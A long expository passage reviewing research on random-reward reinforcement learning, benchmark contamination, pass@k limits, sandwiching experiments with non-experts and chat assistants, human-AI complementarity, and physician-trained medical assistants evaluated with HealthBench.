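The results with random rewards follow the same pattern. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised scores on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised them by 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better, while the weak and useless rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

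Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have memorised. A program generated long arithmetic expressions at random from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Models almost never get every decimal of such an answer right, so the researchers gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true answer. The original formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the true value is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.4 earns about 0.8 and an answer of 8,500 earns just under 0.5.

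They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable. It brought at most a small gain on five-step expressions, and that gain faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and withholding rewards for right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination and not from strong mathematical ability. The evidence for contamination is good, since the model has plainly memorised much of the test. Ruling out mathematical ability is less secure, because random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new. Writing a Python program may help a model organise a geometry problem, but it doesn't help much with ten steps of decimal arithmetic if the model can't run the program. A habit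 that helps only with the first kind of problem would produce the same contrast without any memorised answers.

Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems are changed, which a model that had only stored the answers could not do. But it stops using code when they retell a problem as a different story. It may have memorised solution methods along with the wording that triggers them, which is somewhere between recalling an answer and understanding the problem.

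Later papers have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and favours the explanation that the model retrieves stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and calls the question open. It cites work that finds the bias from limiting probability changes too small to carry a signal, and that reports gains from random rewards on models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random characters and word fragments instead of problems. The outcome depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Apparently, the instruction alone can trigger mathematical habits, which random updates then sometimes strengthen.

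Whichever explanation is right, gains from random rewards show only that the model had the ability before this training. Finding out whether that ability is skill or memory requires a separate test on problems that can't have been in its training data.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Correct rewards helped more than random ones on every test of new problems described so far. The model might have learned something new from them, or they might have been better at bringing out abilities it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving the original model many attempts at each problem.

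Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. With one try per problem, its average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the original model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model solves only A.

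Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. They also found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. In Li and Liu's terms, these solutions were within accessible support, and training only made them more frequent.

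With hundreds of tries, a model can also get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school problems, the original model solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and it gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Luck is hardly a concern for programming tasks, because the code has to pass a series of tests.

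Memorisation is a more serious concern. Many of their experiments tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. An original model may reach the right answer to these problems within a few hundred tries because the solution was in its training data, and a memorised solution would also pass as valid reasoning. Memorisation can't explain all the results, since Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised problems in Minerva, at least for smaller Qwen models.

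In Wu and colleagues' own arithmetic experiment, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. They think the training extended the model's abilities by teaching it to chain single steps of arithmetic that it could already do. But 16 attempts are few by Yue and colleagues' standards, and the original model might have caught up if given 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

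Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A model that finds the right answer once in 500 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which try is right. During training, rewards based on an answer key supply this information. In that sense, the trained model has gained something even if it could already produce all of its solutions before training. Yue and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters and limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time, so their result may not hold for much longer training runs on larger models.

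They did find that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, can extend the range of problems the weaker model can solve. The new solutions then come from the stronger model, which leaves open where that model got them.

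## Non-experts answering exam questions with a chat assistant

In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, people who consulted a chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did in its best setting, and much higher than they did alone. On one of the two tests, people could have reached almost exactly the same score by answering what they knew and copying the assistant on everything else, so the gain there doesn't have to mean that they and the assistant together worked out answers that neither had.

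### Two tests and an unreliable assistant

Both tests use four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues gave only five minutes to participants, who therefore needed the assistant to find the relevant passages.

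The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and could clear the conversation and start again to check whether its answers were consistent. They then chose an option and stated their confidence.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each test. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it. The table shows results for four of the five.

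| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The vote gives more weight to people who were more confident. In the model's best setting, it wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human ratings picked the best attempt. The first model then gave its answer. The expert figure for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit.

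On MMLU, the model clearly beat the average person working alone, but its best setting scored 65.6%, about the same as the 66.0% four people reached by voting. People working with the assistant scored on average 9.4 points higher than that vote, about half of their 18.2-point gain over the average person working alone. On QuALITY, voting hardly helped people who had worked alone.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing too well alone. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. The researchers can't fully rule out cheating, but based on their other contact with the two, they believe one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Excluding them was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide. But both scored higher alone than the remaining participants did with the assistant,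 even when those participants voted. If the two are counted, people working with the assistant did not beat the best unaided human.

Participants said that on MMLU they learned to trust the assistant on facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some said they asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, clearing the assistant's memory in between. On QuALITY, they said they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it.

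They also became overconfident with the assistant. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4%. Even when the combined vote had the highest confidence on the scale, it was wrong on 19% of MMLU questions and 12% of QuALITY questions.

### The deferral baseline

The participants' notes suggest that they caught the assistant's mistakes by questioning it. But they would also have outscored it without catching any mistakes if they knew some answers that it didn't. One can use the published averages to estimate how much this alone would have raised their scores, though Bowman and colleagues did not do this calculation themselves.

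Assume that people either know an answer or guess at random. If they know a share k of the answers and each question has n options, their accuracy alone is

a = k + (1 − k)/n

Solving for k gives

k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options and an accuracy of 57.2%, k is 0.322/0.75, or about 43%. Now let people answer these questions themselves and copy a model with accuracy m on the rest:

deferral baseline = k + (1 − k) × m

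The model's accuracy on MMLU was coincidentally also 57.2%. The baseline is 0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 75.6%, and the observed score was 75.4%.

The 57.2% figure for the model's accuracy is probably too low, because Bowman and colleagues measured it by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, without letting it write anything first. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found that letter-only scores differed from the scores of people chatting with the model by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points when the model could answer in its own words. The 52-billion-parameter assistant also did better when it could write out its reasoning, so the table below gives its baseline with and without written reasoning.

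| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of answers people know | 42.9% | 31.5% |
| Deferral baseline, model asked directly | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Deferral baseline, model's best setting | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Observed score of people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The MMLU score is no higher than either baseline. The QuALITY score is 4.8 points above the lower baseline and slightly below the higher one. Participants could not have reproduced the best setting exactly, because they had no second model to pick the best of 20 attempts, so the right baseline is probably between the two.

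(In the medical example, the nine people averaged about 60% on yes-or-no questions, so they knew about 20% of the answers. Copying a 70% model on the rest would give them 76%, and they scored 78% with its help.)

The baseline's assumptions could make it too high or too low. It treats the model's mistakes as unrelated to the people's, although easy questions are usually easy for both. If the assistant is right on 70% of the MMLU questions that people know, its overall average of 57.2% implies that it is right on only 48% of the others. The baseline would then fall to 70.1%, and the pairs would have gained about five points in some other way, such as by cross-examining the assistant.

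It also assumes that people know which answers they know. This is reasonable for MMLU, where participants' confidence when working alone was close to their accuracy. On QuALITY they underestimated themselves, averaging 38% confidence but 48.6% accuracy, so some might have given up correct answers by deferring. Finally, people often have partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out two of the four options may guess right more often, and may also notice when the assistant has chosen one of those two.

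The samples are small too. People answered one set of 100 questions alone and another with the assistant, while the model took the whole validation set. The margin of error on each assisted score is roughly 4 to 8 points, depending on how often the four participants missed the same questions. The near-perfect match on MMLU is therefore partly luck. The calculation shows that participants could have got the same score without ever catching the assistant in a mistake, but it doesn't prove that they simply deferred.

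The votes provide some further evidence, since voting helps most when people make different mistakes. On MMLU, it added 8.8 points for people working alone but only 2.6 points for people with the assistant. One would expect the smaller gain if people had copied many of the same wrong answers from the assistant. On QuALITY, voting added 9.2 points for people with the assistant and brought them to 86.0%. That is higher than the deferral calculation gives when it starts from the unaided vote of 50.0%, which is 72.8%, or 77.9% with the model's best setting.

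So the QuALITY participants probably did more than defer to the assistant. Part of the gain may come from averaging several conversations with it, which would remove some of its random errors even if nobody checked anything. But these participants could also check its answers against the story. If the assistant produced a quotation, they could search for it and read the surrounding lines. Anyone with half an hour could have found the correct answers in the story.

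### What the assistant and the participants had been given

Bowman and colleagues list several reasons why their experiment falls short of the full sandwiching design, including that participants saw the correct answer after each question. Participants could use this feedback to learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, but someone supervising a model on an unsolved problem wouldn't have it. The feedback probably had little effect on scores. Participants in the assisted condition improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half, and the questions were too varied for one answer to help much with the next.

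The comparison also used expert labels, because the model's prompt in its best MMLU setting included five questions with their correct answers. Bowman and colleagues point out that this may make the model score higher than non-experts could have got it to score by themselves. The examples shrink the pairs' lead over the model, so they don't explain the pairs' success, but they do affect the higher MMLU baseline of 80.4%.

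The most important reservation is about the assistant's training. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the model had, to some extent, received supervised training for the task, because multiple-choice questions of this kind are fairly common on the web. Some of the test questions may also have been in its training text. Either way, the non-experts may have been getting experts' answers through the assistant.

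Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most when a model does something quite different from what it was trained to do. They don't consider free conversation reliable enough for high-stakes use, because participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

### Law, surgery and an invented language

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that participants in Bowman and colleagues' transcripts had deferred to the assistant. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The gap was larger in a second dataset from the same team, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, the number of messages did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in either dataset.

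Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This is plausible. If careful questioning had produced the correct answers, one might expect longer conversations to go with better results. But people also ask more about questions they find hard, whatever their strategy, so longer conversations could have helped and still have ended in more wrong answers than short conversations about easy questions.

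Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which participants would start out knowing very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant's direct answer was right on three of the four. (The methods section names the assistant as GPT-3.5, although the introduction to the experiment mentions GPT-4.) Participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

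Before they talked to the assistant, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but they would have got 75% by always copying the assistant's direct answer.

The deferral calculation shows why people had so much less to add than in the MMLU experiment. The gain from deferral over the model alone is

k + (1 − k) × m − m = k × (1 − m)

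This is the share of answers that people know multiplied by the share that the model gets wrong. On MMLU, it comes to 0.429 × 0.428, or 18.4 percentage points. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people knew about 10% of the answers and the model missed 25%, so even perfect deferral would have gained 2.5 points. The gain also shrinks as models improve. If the MMLU participants had worked with a model that scored 90%, their knowledge would have added at most 4.3 points.

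In 72 cases, participants chose the right answer even though the assistant's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 20 of them, the assistant had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in its replies or worked out the right answer from several of them. The remaining 12 included slips, one person who already knew the answer, and one who broke the rules by looking it up.

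These successes didn't raise the overall score because participants also rejected correct answers. Questioning the assistant made them doubt it, but they weren't good enough at telling when to doubt it. Each of the 192 people faced three questions on which the assistant's direct answer was right, or 576 cases. An overall score of 71% implies that they ended up wrong in about 100 of these, more than the 72 correct answers they gained.

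Half of the participants first read two arguments by the assistant, one for each option. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically reliable. When the assistant's original answer was wrong, however, they did clearly better than the other participants.

### Twenty minutes of research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them check facts online. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4 and then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

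Neither group did better than GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Experts who looked at the suggested points thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

A separate group of ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58.3%. With so few people, the average could easily be several points too high or too low.

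If people can reach 73% by searching and GPT-4 reaches 75% by itself, a good combination should do better than both. On two-option questions, 73% corresponds to knowing 46% of the answers and guessing the rest, so the deferral baseline is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.75 = 86.5%. The participants fell about 12 points short. Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read GPT-4's answer grew more confident in it after their research, even when it was wrong. They attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people who believe an answer notice whatever supports it. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Web searches may also have been least useful for the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

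This result weakens deferral as a description of what people do. To defer well, people must keep their own correct answers when the AI disagrees, and they may not manage that if they see the AI's answer first. The baseline is better read as the score that good deferral would achieve. People can fall well short of it, and those who reach it may have done so by other means.

### Pairs that beat both partners

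People working with an AI often fail to beat the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

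People with an AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an average of −0.23. The result depended heavily on who was stronger:

| Stronger partner | People with the AI, compared with the stronger partner |
|---|---|
| The person | g = 0.46 |
| The AI | g = −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% by itself. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% by itself.

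The bird result is what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, since the pair beat both partners. But every correct answer could have come from one partner or the other. If there were only two options, an accuracy of 81% means people knew 62% of the answers, and the deferral baseline is 89.7%. With more options, people must have known more, and the baseline is higher. At best, the pairs did about as well as good deferral allows. For the hotel reviews, the baseline is 75.7%, and the pairs fell well short of it.

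Synergy is therefore a weaker finding than it sounds. A pair achieves it whenever the partners know different things and the person is reasonably good at telling who is right. Vaccaro and colleagues averaged results across many kinds of task, and those results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages can't predict any single case. Pairs tended to do better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or image, than on decisions. On creation tasks, they slightly outperformed the better partner on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

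Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The agents included 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Most experiments never tested the AI alone, so readers can't tell whether the people contributed anything. The team's checks on the agents' work were also small, and team members did the human checks themselves.

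### Stronger models on similar tests

Chang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a modern repeat of the MMLU test. They recruited 650 online workers to answer 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, either alone or with a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Some participants had to try each question alone before they could open the chat, while others could use it straight away.

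In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Bowman and colleagues found the opposite on questions from the same collection. People with the smaller Llama model did not score lower in mathematics than Llama alone. Averaged over all subjects, GPT-4o alone scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama alone, but people with GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people with Llama.

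The conversations suggest two reasons. Participants often left out information that the model would have had in an ordinary test, where it sees the full question and all the options. These omissions lower the score more when the model is strong. Participants also caught some of the models' mistakes, and they had more to catch with Llama because it made more of them. In early trials, the college-level questions were so hard that most people accepted the AI's first answer.

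(*Sandwiching* experiments have also moved on to other tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies the design to writing software requirements, but mostly with simulated users and a language model as the judge, so it provides little evidence about what real people contribute.)

Pairs can still beat a stronger AI if someone else decides which partner answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI, which could use a search engine, was right on 87.7% of them. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote 80.6%.

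The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict when this share was above 62% and used the people's vote otherwise. Only 280 sentences went to the people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so the handover corrected about 30 sentences on balance:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30

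This raised the overall score to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it was among the best on these same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result, but a range of other cutoffs also produced higher scores than the AI's.

In this arrangement, the extra answers clearly came from the people, who had judged the sentences without seeing the AI's verdict. They could research the sentences online, so much of what they contributed presumably came from the web and not from their own knowledge. The AI was wrong more often on these sentences, and its accuracy fell more than the people's.

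Jain and colleagues then gave people AI help with the 280 sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they could judge the evidence for themselves, and the overall score rose to 91.3%. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pointed to an answer made them less accurate.

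## Lay people and physicians using medical assistants that experts helped to train

Bowman and colleagues worried that their assistant had learned experts' answers from exam questions on the web. The developers of today's medical assistants recruit physicians to write, correct and grade answers during post-training. If a lay person with such an assistant scores as well as a physician, the assistant may have learned the answers from physicians.

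### How experts' knowledge gets into an assistant

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the new work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions based on cases from her career, sometimes as the patient and sometimes as the doctor, and grades the replies. She corrects any that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals by the hour for AI developers.

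Experts like Chiao can supply several kinds of training data:

- **Written answers.** A physician writes or corrects a reply, which the developer uses as a demonstration in supervised fine-tuning.
- **Ratings.** A physician scores a reply or picks the better of two, and the developer trains a reward model on the verdicts.
- **Rubrics.** A physician lists what a good reply to a particular question must and must not contain. A language model can then check any number of replies against the list.
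- **Reward tasks.** An expert writes a hard problem with a known answer for use in reinforcement learning.

Rubrics are the least obvious of these. Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C, and a physician writes this rubric for the reply:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby today | +8 |
| Asks about feeding, breathing and alertness | +3 |
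| Uses words that a parent will understand | +2 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the fever passes | −8 |

The highest possible score is 13. A plainly worded reply that sends the baby to a doctor but asks no questions gets 10 points, or 77%. A reply that asks all the right questions in plain words but then suggests waiting gets −3. If the developer rewards high scores, the model learns to send feverish infants to a doctor, even if many parents in its pretraining text advised each other to wait. The first line of the rubric contains the right answer, although the physician never wrote a reply and may never see the thousands that the model produces in training.

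Developers buy a lot of this work. Gold cites an estimate that the market is worth at least $17 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that they use detailed rubrics to grade how well a model drafts a legal brief or a financial memo. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as Mercor's customers. Surge AI, another firm in this market, supplied Bowman and colleagues' participants and was valued by investors at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

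Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Fast Company's reporting, says Surge AI supplies training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It also says Mercor's experts write clinical cases hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Physicians are offered $110 to $250 an hour, and the average for all Mercor experts is $111.

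These figures allow a rough estimate of how much expert time goes into the models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports, from financial documents obtained by The Information, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose models, and that it passes about two thirds of its revenue on to its contractors. At $111 an hour, two thirds of $614 million pays for about 3.7 million hours of work in six months, from one supplier. That total includes work by lawyers, bankers and wine experts, and the physicians' share isn't public.

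### What developers disclose

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the number of reviewed outputs had passed 700,000 by June and that the physicians came from 26 specialties. Meta discloses less than OpenAI does. Its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) mentions that more than 1,000 physicians helped "curate training data", which could mean writing answers, grading them or choosing which texts to include.

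Both companies say that physicians helped to train their models, but neither announcement describes where the labels came from in enough detail to trace an answer to its source. OpenAI doesn't say which replies physicians rewrote and which they only scored, or how the feedback entered the training of any particular model. Neither company says how much worse its model would do without the physicians, or whether it also bought medical labels from firms such as Mercor. Both have a commercial reason to withhold this, since good rubrics are expensive and a competitor could reuse them.

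### Physicians' knowledge at second hand

Suppose the company in the medical example gives its nine non-experts a commercial assistant. Together they get 85 of the 100 questions right, as many as a typical physician. Such an assistant would help people who have a medical question and no doctor nearby, but the result doesn't show that people without medical training can supervise a medical model. Physicians had already done much of the supervising when they helped train the assistant, and the developer couldn't hire anyone to write rubrics for questions that no physician can answer.

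It's hard to say how much of the 85 depends on the physicians. They may have contributed little, since the Llama models did almost as well on some tasks with their own labels as with correct ones. In that case, the physicians would mostly have elicited what the assistant had already learned from pretraining text, much of it written by other physicians. But reward models trained on 5,000 human labels did better on hard comparisons than those trained without them. To find out, the company would need a version of the same assistant that no physician had helped to train, which developers don't normally release.

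### Lay people with a chatbot

Users may not benefit from an assistant's medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed this in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and a panel of doctors decided the right course of action for each. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain, most of them without medical training. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search.

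Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, for example whether to call an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Newsmax's *AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the results:

| | Models alone | People with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

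People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

The deferral baseline assumes that people can copy the model's answer, but here the answer depended on what they told it. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. One reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. The other described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room.

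About half of the mistakes appeared to come from users, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, and that they couldn't tell which advice to follow because its replies mixed good with bad.

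The participants were acting out invented illnesses, and real patients may describe their own symptoms better. The models are also out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company had retired the model in the trial and that newer ones were significantly better at health questions. They may be, but the old models already identified a relevant condition almost every time when they had the full scenario. To close the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%, a chatbot mainly has to ask for the details that its user left out. OpenAI reports progress on this in its own evaluations, but a new trial with ordinary users would be better evidence.

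### Physicians with a chatbot

GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a trial by Goh and colleagues, even though physicians know better than lay people which symptoms matter. The 50 physicians worked through written cases, and expert raters scored their reasoning without knowing who had used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such research, reports a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

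The physicians could therefore have gained a lot by handing in GPT-4's answers. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations. Recchia and colleagues did find that non-experts often rejected correct answers from their assistant.

A later trial had better results for physicians working with AI. In it, 92 physicians worked through five cases that called for decisions about treatment and follow-up, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 10.2. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which might account for some of the gain. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns that the two trials' results may differ because of the tasks, the scoring or how physicians used the model,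 so the contrast doesn't prove that AI helps more with treatment than with diagnosis.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test for health assistants, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric. OpenAI created the test with help from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) confirms that physicians wrote the rubrics. A model writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI also made, checks that reply against the rubric, much as in the fever example.

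Under this kind of scoring, several minor points can make up for a missing important one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, is stricter. It has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten.

Arora and colleagues, who built HealthBench, also asked physicians to write replies and graded them in the same way. Some physicians wrote without AI, some could start from drafts by OpenAI's September 2024 models, and others could start from drafts by its April 2025 models. Physicians without AI scored lower than the models. Physicians given the older drafts improved on them, but those given the newer drafts did not.

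Physicians may have had nothing left to add to the newer drafts. People can add less to a human-AI pair as the model improves, as in the deferral calculation. But physicians may also have improved the drafts in ways the rubric didn't measure. A physician who cuts a long draft down to the two things a worried parent needs to know has probably improved it, yet may lose points for every item cut. Most physicians are also not used to writing to chatbot users. And OpenAI had been collecting physicians' feedback since about the beginning of 2024, so the newer models may have learned to write the kind of reply that scores well on such rubrics.

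OpenAI ran a similar comparison in 2026 with people as judges. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models and rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that ChatGPT's free users get, above both the physicians and the older models. OpenAI doesn't say whether any members of the panel had also given feedback for training.

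Taken at face value, this result supports the claim that the model exceeds each labeller, at least in writing such replies. One physician wrote each reply, while the model had learned from the feedback of more than 260. If one physician forgets to ask about pregnancy and another forgets to ask about allergies, a model trained on feedback from both can learn to ask about both. Testing whether the model exceeds the pooled labellers would require comparing it with several physicians writing each reply together, since they might have caught the same omissions.

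### When the same profession trains and grades

An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* that many of the physicians who helped to develop ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that it built this "physician-led approach" into the model and that it evaluates the model with HealthBench. To some extent, the same people taught the model what a good answer is and wrote the test used to evaluate it.

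This can happen without any leaked test questions. A model can learn physicians' standards from one set of conversations and apply them correctly to another. But a mistake in those standards will affect both the training and the test. In 1980, most physicians believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. If they had trained a model and written its rubrics, it would have got full marks for recommending antacids, while a model that suggested a bacterial infection, which turned out to be the usual cause, would have lost points.

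Kaul and Khurshid (2026) describe a recent case of this kind in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*. A woman had repeated inflammation of the pancreas, and her doctors found a variant in the gene that is faulty in cystic fibrosis. They gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the inflammation went away. Kaul and Khurshid turned her case into a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was "effective, with low certainty". They then ran the automated checks that other researchers had used to validate a medical benchmark. In these checks, a Gemini model compares the answers with the drug's official label. The checks accepted the answer "ineffective", because a label covers only approved uses.

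When Kaul and Khurshid added the published report of the woman's case, Gemini chose the right answer. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose inflammation seemed to come from alcohol. The model could evidently reason about the question, but the document it had to treat as the truth was incomplete. One recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, which is why the correct answer includes the words "low certainty".

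Agreement among the graders can't reveal mistakes they share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed more when a question left out necessary context, but no more when the medicine was uncertain. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements.

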